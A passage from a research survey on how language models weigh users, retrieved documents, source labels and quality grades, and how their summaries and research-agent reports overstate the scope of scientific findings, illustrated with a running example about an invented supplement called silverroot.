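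| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The separation between deference to users and deference to sources is convincing in Qwen and GPT-OSS. In OLMo it is only one-way, since removing the source direction reduced deference to users at least as much as removing the user direction did. The researchers could not interpret the results from a fourth model, because removing a direction tied to its general assistant persona had a similar effect on deference to sources.

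These results are easier to reconcile with those of Shapira and colleagues than the papers' titles imply. The source and user directions were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large part the directions share represents that somebody has endorsed an answer, and the small remainder represents who did. They present this as an interpretation and did not isolate the shared part. If they are right, it would explain why crude interventions weaken both kinds of deference while more selective ones can weaken mainly one. They also did not test whether models still accepted correct information from a source after the operation, so the operation may have the same drawback as removing the weights.

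### Users against documents in 27 models

A retrieval-grounded assistant usually has to weigh its built-in knowledge, the user's view and the documents against one another. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families do this, all now well behind the frontier. Each multiple-choice question, on common sense or school mathematics, was asked in 13 versions. One version had no added claim. Four had a single claim, right or wrong, from either the user or a document. The other eight had a claim from each, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders.

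To compare the influences, they fitted a logistic regression to each model's answers. With simplified symbols, it is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bP* + *u*₀*U* + *u*₁*UV* + *d*₀*D* + *d*₁*DW*.

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, and *P* is 1 if the model is right unaided. *U* is 1 if the user makes a claim, and *V* is 1 if that claim is correct. *D* and *W* do the same for the document. The user-to-document reliance ratio is then

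*e*^(*u*₀ + *u*₁) / *e*^(*d*₀ + *d*₁).

For GPT-4o mini on the mathematics questions, a correct claim multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 4 when it came from the user and by about 8 when it came from a document, so the ratio was 0.5. The formula measures how much correct claims help, but it does not directly measure how much false claims from either source mislead the model.

Documents had more influence (a ratio below 1) in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset. The ratio averaged 0.895, so the typical preference was mild. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened the preference for documents, lowering the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen models.

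The falling ratio of user to document influence counts against the view that post-training mainly teaches models to please users, but it doesn't mean that users lost influence. In Llama 3 8B on the common-sense questions, post-training raised the user's factor from 10.0 to 12.5 and the document's by more, from 7.8 to 11.4.

To see whether models could tell helpful claims from harmful ones, Li, Chu and colleagues used two conditional probabilities, calculated from the versions with a single claim:

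- Correct adherence rate = *P*(the model keeps its answer | its answer was right and the claim is wrong)
- Correct deference rate = *P*(the model adopts the claim | its answer was wrong and the claim is right)

Most of the 27 models changed their answers readily, which raises a model's deference score and lowers its adherence score. Average deference was between 0.78 and 0.90, depending on the dataset and source, but average adherence was only between 0.31 and 0.41. On average, models abandoned well over half of their correct answers when contradicted. In one comparison, they kept 41% of their correct answers when the false claim came from a user, but only 31% when it came from a document.

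The order of the claims mattered more than the mild preference for documents. A claim had more influence when it came last, just before the question. On the common-sense questions, the user's median share of a model's total reliance was 29.1% when the user's claim came last and 19.9% when it came first. The document's share was 21.7% in the first case and 35.8% in the second, so the typical model relied more on whichever of the two came last. A company's choice of prompt template could therefore determine which one its assistant favours.

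The team then fine-tuned two small models on a mixture of all 13 versions, always with the correct answer as the target. Adherence rose from 0.18 to 0.67 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.25 to 0.59 for Llama 3 8B. Deference fell to 0.65 for both, from 0.92 for Qwen and 0.86 for Llama. After training, the models resisted false claims much better but rejected about a third of the corrections they needed.

One estimate of discrimination is deference minus the rate at which a model abandons correct answers. For Qwen, this rises from 0.92 − 0.82 = 0.10 before the fine-tuning to 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32 after it. For Llama, it rises from 0.11 to 0.24. The improvement is larger than the one from fine-tuning on the same questions with no claims added.

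What the models learned is less clear. A correct claim and a false one had the same wording apart from the answer, and neither came with any support, so the only way to tell them apart was to know the subject. A model could get better at telling them apart by keeping its own answer when its confidence was high and accepting the claim when its confidence was low, without getting any better at judging sources.

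### From bare assertions to whole passages

Most of the evidence so far has the same limitation. A typical prompt from the 27-model study, "The answer is bank, documents say", mentions documents but doesn't include any. In the other experiments, the statements attributed to professors, textbooks and verified sources were also mostly one sentence long. These tests measure how much a model trusts a source's label when it has no other information to judge by. In the silverroot case, the assistant would receive "a trial says it works only in over-60s" instead of the trial report with its sample, control group and results.

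The source label can have less effect when the text is even slightly richer. Li, Chu and colleagues also wrote versions that put the answer in a statement about the question, such as a claim that somebody earns $64 a day selling eggs at the market. With these versions, the average user-to-document ratio rose from about 0.85 to 0.97 on the common-sense questions and from 0.84 to 0.99 on the mathematics, so it made almost no difference whether the statement came from the user or a document.

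With whole passages, some models have instead favored the user's material over the database's. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, took Wikipedia passages that answered a question and made false copies by replacing the answer with another name, date or number and having a model reword the text. They then put one version in the prompt as the user's material and the other as a database search result. In each of six older models, a false passage from the user caused more wrong answers than a false passage from the database. With the database passage first, ChatGPT 3.5 answered wrongly 11.6% of the time when the user's passage was false and 5.4% when the database's was. For the open model Mistral, the figures were 19.8% and 2.5%. A later test on Llama 3 8B gave 21.5% and 6.1%.

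The researchers attribute this to undue trust in the user's authority as a human. They also tried putting the user's passage first and second, and concluded that order was not an important factor. Their figures only partly support that conclusion. When the user's passage came first, the gap between user and database shrank in all six models, and in the open model Vicuna it fell from 23.1 points to 1.5. This matches the 27-model study, where the last position had an advantage.

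Part of the remaining gap may come from models simply following instructions. The database passage came with a label, while the user's passage came with a request to "read the following paragraphs and answer my questions". A model that relied on those paragraphs was doing roughly what the user asked, however much authority it gave the user. The experiment cannot show how large the gap would be without that request.

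The models also could not have found the false passage by reading carefully, unless the substituted answer clashed with the rest of the text or with what they already knew. Li, Guo and colleagues told five of the models the source of each passage and asked them directly which was more credible. The models chose correctly between 48.7% and 59.0% of the time, hardly better than chance. When given only the true passage, they answered the question correctly 88–94% of the time.

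People paste documents into assistants and ask questions about them. If someone had pasted in the silverroot seller's page and asked one of these older models to read it, the model might well have given the page more weight than if it had appeared in a list of search results, although it would be no better as evidence.

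## Do assistants weigh retrieved sources by their quality?

A search about silverroot returns a trial report, an uncontrolled study and a seller's page, and a good answer has to weigh them differently. Researchers have tested whether models do this in two ways. Some change a passage's content and hide its source, while others keep the content and change the source. Their results seem to conflict because they depend on which of the two the researchers changed.

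### When the model sees only the text

Wan and colleagues did the best-known early work, using questions on which web sources disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model two real paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and repeated this with many pairs. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model's answer matched the one it supported. For example, if a paragraph was paired with ten others, in both orders, and the model's answer matched it in 14 of the 20 trials, its win rate would be 0.7.

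For every model except GPT-4, a paragraph's win rate rose strongly with its similarity to the question. When the team edited the paragraphs, adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no information about the subject. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone sometimes lowered the win rate and otherwise helped no more than the control edit, which added "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

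The result for references is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because another language model had added the references to an otherwise similar argument. They gave the argument little real support, so a sensible reader might ignore them too. No edit turned a weak study into a strong one, so the experiment can't show that models would overlook the difference between the two.

### When only the source changes

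Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, kept the content constant instead. They took fictional entities, such as people, buildings and products, from the NeoQA dataset and described each in two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. No model could settle the resulting 7,440 conflicts from built-in knowledge. They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, and asked 13 open-weight models which version was right.

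Their measure is how much the sources change the model's answer. If *P*(*A*) is the probability that the model chooses the detail in table A, then

source preference = *P*(*A* | tables with sources) − *P*(*A* | the same tables without sources).

Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.52 when neither table has a source, and 0.70 when A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 0.18. Subtracting removes any leaning toward A that the model had without the sources. The researchers averaged this difference over all the conflicts and showed each pair of tables in both orders.

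Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. In the combined ranking, governments came first, newspapers second and individuals last. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

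If models relied only on surface cues, changing the source should have had little effect, so this result is evidence that they don't rely on those cues alone. It does not show that their ranking of sources is correct. A civil registry is an excellent source for a date of birth but a poor one for whether the government's policies work, and Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking suits every context.

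These findings are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues, who left out web addresses, dates and page headings, so their models could judge a source only by its prose. In the later study, the two tables were almost identical and so equally relevant, and the source was one of the few differences a model could use to choose between them. A model might rely on relevance when one passage fits the question better, and on the source when both fit equally well. Neither experiment tested which a model follows when the two conflict, as when the silverroot seller's page repeats the question's wording and a journal article does not.

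A model's statements about which sources it trusts don't reliably predict which ones it follows. Schuster and colleagues asked each model which of two sources was more credible and compared its answer with its choices between conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference matched the direction of the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In another 38, both preferences were significant but went in opposite directions. For example, Gemma 3 27B rated older people as more credible but sided with younger people when resolving conflicts. Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in older models, whose ratings of a paragraph's persuasiveness had little relation to its win rate against conflicting paragraphs.

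Most models also seldom chose "Can't be answered" after the researchers added it as an option, even when neither table had a source and nothing favoured one over the other.

### Repeated claims

If each of three independent reports is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, then by Bayes's rule they multiply the odds that the claim is true by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Three copies of one report multiply the odds by only 3.

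Schuster and colleagues tested this with conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, the strongest and weakest sources in their ranking. When two users each had their own copy of the same table, all 13 models sided with the users, and the average preference shifted by 33.9 points. When both users' names appeared above a single table, the models still sided with the government, and the shift was only 6.2 points. Two users backed the claim in both cases, so the layout must have caused most of the difference. Printing one user's table twice shifted the preference by 30.0 points and again reversed the preference, although no additional user had endorsed the claim.

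In practice, copied documents are usually reworded. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and an average of nine web documents for each. For a sample of 200 questions, it gave four models up to ten documents opposing their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The paraphrases changed more answers in every model. The gap was smallest in Qwen3 32B, which changed 73.7% of its answers after paraphrases and 67.3% after different documents. It was largest in a Gemini 2.5 model, which changed 75.6% after paraphrases and 63.7% after different documents.

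One or two different documents changed more of Llama 3.1 70B's answers than one or two paraphrases did, and paraphrases changed more only as their number grew. Some of the paraphrases' later advantage may come from the quality of the documents. Automatic graders rated about three quarters of the collection weak, so a set of different documents could contain many poor arguments, while a set of paraphrases repeated one decent argument. Naphade considered the strength ratings too subjective to use in the experiments, so they cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of quality.

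The effect also weakened when the model already had one document on each side. Answers changed less often, and Llama 3.1 70B then gave different documents relatively more weight than paraphrases, although smaller models sometimes still favoured the paraphrases. This is encouraging for assistants whose searches find both sides, but it helps less when someone asks about silverroot and the search returns six shops that have all rewritten the manufacturer's press release.

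Removing exact duplicates before the model reads them is easy, but recognising that six pages share an origin is harder. Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. They therefore trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer as it would have done without the repetition. In simplified notation, the training minimised

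*L* = 0.2 · KL(*T*(*U*), *S*(*U*)) + 0.8 · KL(*T*(*U*), *S*(*R*)),

where *T* is the original model and *S* the copy in training. *U* is a prompt without repetition and *R* is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL is a standard measure of how far the second set of answer probabilities is from the first. The first term preserves the original source preferences, and the second penalises the copy if a repeated table changes its answer.

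When a government claim competed with a claim that had no source, the training and a prompt to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model retained 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals, so its effect extended to new kinds of source. It may also have taught the model to discount independent confirmation, because it rewarded the model for treating a second copy as worthless. The researchers did not check whether the model still gave proper weight to a second report from someone who had investigated independently.

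### Knowing which source is better

An assistant can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly and then fail to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits this distinction to Learn2Discern, a benchmark that pairs altered answers with real news outlets. Labelling the better source can address the first failure, but the second needs a different remedy because a label cannot make the model act on that information.

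Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured both. In their scenarios, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where an item is, and each has a record of past reports that later checks confirmed or refuted. The researchers swapped the two records and left the current claims alone. If one observer supports A and the other supports B, the effect of the swap is

Δ = *P*(B | B's observer has the better record) − *P*(B | A's observer has the better record).

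A model that chooses B 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second has an effect of 60 percentage points. The researchers also asked the models, in a separate request, which observer had the better record. They varied whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one, and the quality of the current evidence, for instance by leaving out part of the item's identifier in a photograph or log. The table gives the results for six of the 13 models, with the last three columns in percentage points.

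| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of evidence quality | Effect of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

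All six models could identify the observer with the better record, but they differed widely in how much they used that record. The disputes had no correct answer, so the size of an effect doesn't by itself show good judgement. Still, when nothing else separates two claims, choosing the one from the observer with the better record will be right most often. By that reasoning, GPT-6 Sol's 100-point effect isn't an overreaction, and Qwen3.8's effect of zero is hard to defend.

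Individual models also did well on some measures and poorly on others. GPT-5.4 almost ignored the records but responded strongly to whether reports were independent, while GPT-6 Sol did the reverse. The quality of the current evidence had little influence on any of the 13 models, with a largest effect of 15.1 points. Of these measures, evidence quality is the closest to noticing that the silverroot study had no comparison group, though the defect tested was a missing identifier, which is much simpler than a poor study design.

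Two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models did not use the records by default, but could when told how. Adding an explicit principle for weighing sources to an organised summary of the evidence raised the effect of the records by 39.2 and 47.2 points in these models. A 9-billion-parameter model showed no comparable improvement.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compared how well seven small open models use reliability and recency to choose between conflicting sources. The models received a series of risk readings and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions. In some prompts, one source was newer. In others, one was marked as unreliable, either by a note in the summary about corrupted data or by blanks in place of half the readings. Most models made many more mistakes when they had to go by reliability than by recency.

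The researchers conclude that models follow recency more consistently than stated reliability. The scores support this, but the reliability test was less fair than the recency test. The task was to predict the next minute's risk, and newer readings are better evidence for that. Blanked readings are a poor sign of unreliability, because the remaining ones may be accurate. In one sample prompt, a machine's four remaining readings fell from 0.36 to 0.16, well below the 0.5 that counts as high risk, while the summary described a high level. The benchmark scores "high" as correct, but an engineer might reasonably believe the readings. The note about corrupted data is a better test of whether models respect a warning.

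Models did worst in a third test, where the prompt included a forecast, always wrong, from an external tool that had supposedly analysed the same observations. Qwen3 and Gemma models often scored near zero when the observations came before the forecast. Llama and Mistral models followed the forecast much less often. The order of the two sources affected the scores throughout.

### Claims that only sound supported

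A model can't judge a source by a track record it doesn't have. On a shopping page, the seller writes the text and can make its claims as specific and confident as it likes. *GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such claims improve a product's ranking, using 50 shopping queries. A language model ranked five products after the researchers had rewritten one product's description. One version added claims that listings, buyer reviews or certification registries supported. Other versions added unsupported claims of the same kind, irrelevant detail of similar length, or unsupported claims worded as though an outside source had made them.

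With Qwen2.5 7B as the ranker, unsupported detail raised a product's normalised rank by 0.065 to 0.092 compared with the plain description. Normalised rank gain is the number of places gained divided by the four places available, so even the larger figure is about 0.37 of a place. The third-party voice gained 0.018 to 0.042, which was not significantly different from no gain, so the experiment offers no good evidence that it works. Newer models showed weaker results, with one significant difference for MiMo-v2.5 and none for GLM-5.3-Flash.

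The ranker had no access to the listings, reviews and registries, so it could only tell true specifications from invented ones by how plausible they sounded. Xia and colleagues next gave the missing information to a separate scoring step, which deducted points for unsupported claims. The share of products reaching the top three then fell from 65% to 43% for those with unsupported detail, and from 61% to 39% for those with the third-party voice. Products with honest descriptions kept their places. When the researchers added records supporting the invented claims but left the descriptions unchanged, the rates returned to 65% and 61%, so the scoring step must have been using the records, not just the descriptions.

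That success depended on labels the researchers had created along with the claims. When tested against labels from human annotators, all three automatic judges fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance. The best found 82% of the unsupported claims and the weakest 27%. Honest sellers also dropped in the ranking when the file lacked evidence for their claims. An assistant that marks down whatever it can't verify will therefore put small firms and new research at a disadvantage.

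### Quality grades in the prompt

Developers can grade each piece of evidence beforehand and give the model the grade along with the evidence. *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from Chinese diabetes guidelines. Software extracted short facts from the guidelines, for example that patients with high uric acid should use diuretics with caution. It gave each fact a quality score *Q* between 0 and 1 and sorted the facts into three tiers: core (0.85 or more), extended (0.70 to 0.85) and exploratory (below 0.70).

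The system used the grades twice. It first ranked the facts by

score = 0.4 · *Q* + 0.6 · relevance.

A fact with a relevance of 0.95 and a quality of 0.50 scores 0.77, so it ranks below a fact with a relevance of 0.80 and a quality of 0.90, which scores 0.84. The prompt grouped the chosen facts by tier and instructed the model to rely mainly on core facts and never to present exploratory ones as definite.

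On 301 questions, adding quality to the ranking significantly cut the share of answers that omitted the required knowledge, from 8.3% to 5.0% (*p* = 0.031). Adding the tiers to the prompt cut the share that conflicted with the guidelines or the facts drawn from them from 4.7% to 2.7%, or from roughly 14 answers to 8, but this change was not significant by itself (*p* = 0.180). The complete system conflicted with that evidence far less often than the same model without retrieval, which did so on 16.3% of questions, but most of that gain came from supplying the evidence at all.

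The tiers also measure something narrower than their names suggest, because *Q* grades how well a fact was extracted and not the medical evidence behind it. *Q* depends on whether the fact fits the expected format, how many models extracted it, how many passages support it and whether a person has checked it. A guideline's recommendation based on weak trials could therefore be a core fact if the software had copied it correctly. Hu and colleagues also did not swap the tiers while keeping the facts the same, so they cannot tell whether the model responded to the grades, the grouping or the advice to be cautious.

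### Swapping the labels and keeping the text

Experiments that swap explicit quality labels on unchanged passages are rare. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) report the most direct one in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave fact-checking models a claim and several passages, with a label for how far to trust each source. They then swapped the "high" and "low" labels, keeping every passage and source name unchanged. The models returned a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), a confidence level and a decision on whether to search further.

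Su and colleagues hold that labels should affect confidence and searching but not the verdict, which should follow the text. Confidence and searching each changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, so the models clearly treated the labels as signs of reliability. But in cases where the model was at least 70% confident before or after the label swap, verdicts also changed: 7.6% of Qwen3 4B's in the main test, 10.5% of Qwen3 8B's, and 20.3% of those from Veri-R1, a model other researchers had trained for fact-checking. Veri-R1's rate reached 50% in another test.

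All these changes count as mistakes only under the researchers' standard, and they acknowledge that other standards are defensible. One claim, that US immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members, rested on two figures from the agency's own website. When both labels dropped from high to low, a trained version of Qwen3 4B changed its verdict from "supported" to "not enough information". That looks like a proportionate response to learning that the only source is unreliable. A change from "supported" to "refuted" is much harder to justify when all the labels drop together, because distrusting a source is no reason to believe the opposite of what it reports. Reversals between those two verdicts made up 13–40% of the changes in the main test.

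Training can make a model rely more on trust labels. After a short period of reinforcement learning for correct verdicts, the share of Qwen3 8B's verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. Trust was not part of the reward, but every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, which made the label a useful shortcut. Stating the researchers' rule in the prompt also increased the number of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons. The increase came mostly from switches involving "not enough information", because the same prompt included advice against committing when all the evidence was low-trust.

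Two other experiments found that signs of quality can affect confidence without affecting the answer. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models read identical text labeled as either their own work or another assistant's. They rated their "own" text about 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale, but corrected every wrong answer under both labels. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with evidence from different sources, comparing a reputable authority with an anonymous post, and a controlled experiment with a casual witness. Both models stated higher confidence with the stronger evidence, but their accuracy did not always improve.

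Kim and colleagues also tried explanations that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. GPT-3.5 answered 67.0% of the questions correctly with no evidence, 84.1% with sound evidence and 85.4% with the lucky guesses. It adopted a guess as readily as a proper explanation, but its average stated confidence was 0.84 after the guesses and 0.94 after the sound evidence. Lower confidence is about right when an assistant has only a guess to go on, but the drop was much smaller when confidence was measured from the model's answer probabilities or by repeated sampling.

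None of these experiments varies the grade given to clinical evidence. Researchers could easily test the effect of the grade directly by giving an assistant the silverroot trial report twice, changing only the panel's grade from "moderate" to "very low". With the "moderate" grade, the assistant should answer that silverroot probably lowers blood pressure in adults over 60, and with the "very low" grade, that its effect on them is very uncertain.

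## Do stated limits on a claim survive into the answer?

An assistant can cite the right silverroot study and still claim too much. The table shows five ways this can happen.

| What changes | What the evidence supports | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| A sample becomes a population | In the trial, silverroot lowered blood pressure in adults over 60. | In the trial, silverroot lowered blood pressure in adults. |
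| Past becomes present | Silverroot lowered blood pressure in the trial's participants over 12 weeks. | Silverroot lowers blood pressure in people like the trial's participants. |
| An association becomes a cause | Forty adults had lower blood pressure after eight weeks of taking silverroot. | Silverroot cut blood pressure by 9 points in 40 adults. |
| A finding becomes advice | Silverroot probably lowers blood pressure somewhat in adults over 60. | Adults over 60 should take silverroot. |
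| A hedge disappears | Silverroot probably lowers blood pressure in adults over 60. | Silverroot lowers blood pressure in adults over 60. |

How much these changes matter depends on the evidence. The randomised trial justifies a causal claim, but the uncontrolled study does not. Advice needs information that neither study provides, such as how silverroot compares with ordinary blood-pressure drugs. The change of tense is often harmless, because people run trials to learn what a treatment will do for others like the participants.

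The changes can also occur together, as in "Silverroot lowers blood pressure", which drops the age group, the past tense and the hedge. Such a sentence is called a generic, meaning that it describes a whole category without a number or a word like "some" or "most". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and warns that different audiences may interpret generics differently.

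### Summaries of scientific papers

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines 4,900 summaries by ten models for overstatement. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They summarised 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full clinical papers.

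Two coders recorded whether the conclusions of each text contained a generic claim, a present-tense claim about results, or a recommendation. The researchers counted an overgeneralisation when a summary contained one of these features and the original did not. A third person, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and largely agreed (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement).

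In one case, the original abstract reported that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the dose, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts had one.

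| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The share of Llama 3.3's summaries that contained a generalised conclusion was about four and a half times the share of abstracts that did. The paper describes the summaries as 39 times as likely to contain one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts on this measure.

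Asking for accuracy led to more generalised conclusions in every model in the table except Claude. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they are trying not to. The prompt also didn't mention scope or tense, so it didn't specifically indicate that "lowers" would be inaccurate. That could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it increased generalisation. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, did reduce generalisation, with odds 76% lower at a setting of 0 than at 0.7.

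For the 100 clinical papers, the researchers also had summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These summaries did not generalise significantly more than the papers did. When GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarised the same papers, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high as in the expert summaries. Experts writing for other experts set a high standard, and university press releases might have generalised more.

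These figures measure departures from the original wording, which are not always errors. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. Under their coding, the good answer that silverroot "probably lowers" blood pressure in adults over 60 would overgeneralise a report that silverroot "lowered" it. Models rarely narrowed a broad conclusion, and the six more recent ones did so in at most 7% of their summaries.

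The coding also had no category for lost hedges or for associations restated as causes, although both occur. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The paper lists this as a change of tense, but the shift from association to cause matters more.

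Confident wording isn't a reliable sign of high model confidence either. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared open models before and after developers trained them further on scientific texts. The science-trained models wrote more assertively while assigning lower probabilities to their own words. The test used the models' built-in knowledge, so it does not show how they would handle a hedge in a passage.

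### What newer models do

The models in the 2025 study are now well behind the frontier. Current models are good at recognising a paper's limits when asked directly, but in ordinary answers they still overstate what papers cover.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six GPT-6 and Claude 5 systems whether anyone had already studied various research questions. For forty of the questions, the right answer was no, because they came from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training and were excluded from the search. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol replied, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." It cited a paper that studied other privacy settings and used much more of each user's history.

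The answers to these questions contained 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or setting. An independent check found that 34 were wrong because the paper differed in several parts. When the models checked the papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims on a larger set of constructed questions, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

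GPT-6 Astra had the largest gap between judgement and answer. It judged 98% of the 40 questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but clearly told the user so in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In most of its other answers, it said the question was open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it. When Zyskind gave 22 models the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps (capability and gap size had a correlation of 0.81).

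The models therefore seem to lose the limits mainly while writing the answer. Telling them to state their judgement first raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, because their later descriptions of earlier work still made the question sound partly answered. Language models did the marking, and Astra, one of the systems tested, graded the papers' coverage. But when Zyskind excluded Astra's answers, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims about papers.

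Direct questions also produced good results in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which tested models on papers about microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted nothing in 75 answers each, but 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something the experts had included. An omission matters here only if the missing detail limits the finding.

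### Smoothing over disagreements between sources

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, have to combine many papers into a few conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. They measured smoothing in four steps.

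1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and keeps the hedges and conditions attached to each.
2. One agent searches every cited document for evidence that supports a conclusion. Another searches for evidence that contradicts or limits it, and for the successes of rival approaches.
3. The software sorts all this evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point can be compared.
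4. GPT-5 identifies the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence, and gives a score from 1 to 5.

A score of 1 means the conclusion can stand, and a 2 means it needs an added caveat. A 3 means its scope, certainty or another important element has to change. A 4 means it has to be narrowed substantially or changed to a mixed verdict, and a 5 means it has to be replaced. "Silverroot lowers blood pressure" would probably score 3, because the direction of the effect is right but the sentence needs an age range and a "probably".

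The score measures how far a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, not what share of the contrary findings the report left out. One report concluded that a form of reinforcement learning would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The agents found 61 pieces of evidence for this and 77 that might count against it, but the conclusion scored only 2. Most of the 77 showed that the method would not work everywhere, but a method can be mainstream without working everywhere.

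The researchers scored about 5,700 conclusions from seven systems on four sets of questions. The table shows results for the largest set, 65 questions about AI research.

| System | Average score | No change needed (1) | Important change needed (3–5) | Severe (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 37.0% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 37.0% | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 19.1% | 51.5% | 3.6% |
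| QUEST (open) | 2.50 | 18.1% | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 13.8% | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 2.57 | 12.0% | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 1.6% | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Claude models did well in the 2025 summaries but worse than the GPT models here. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a model that summarises one abstract faithfully may still overstate what twenty papers show together.

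Some of the smoothing was the familiar loss of scope, and some came from phrases such as "definitively proves". Another pattern occurs only when an agent combines findings. Suppose a separate trial had found that eating less salt lowers blood pressure by 4 points. "Silverroot and a low-salt diet together lower it by 9 points" would combine two supported findings into a claim nobody has tested. In a real example, a report concluded that three ways of making models cheaper to run would together prevent delays, although the sources had not tested them together.

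The percentages are rough. Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions and gave the same score 58% of the time. GPT-5 matched one of them almost as often (56%), but that researcher agreed with only 62% of its scores of 3 or more. GPT-5 also gave Luna better scores than the researcher did (an average of 1.71 rather than 1.96, where lower is better) and Gemini worse ones (3.04 rather than 2.71), so its scores probably exaggerate the gap between them. The researcher and judges from Google and Anthropic all ranked the three systems in this check in the same order as GPT-5 did.

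### Limits the agent never read

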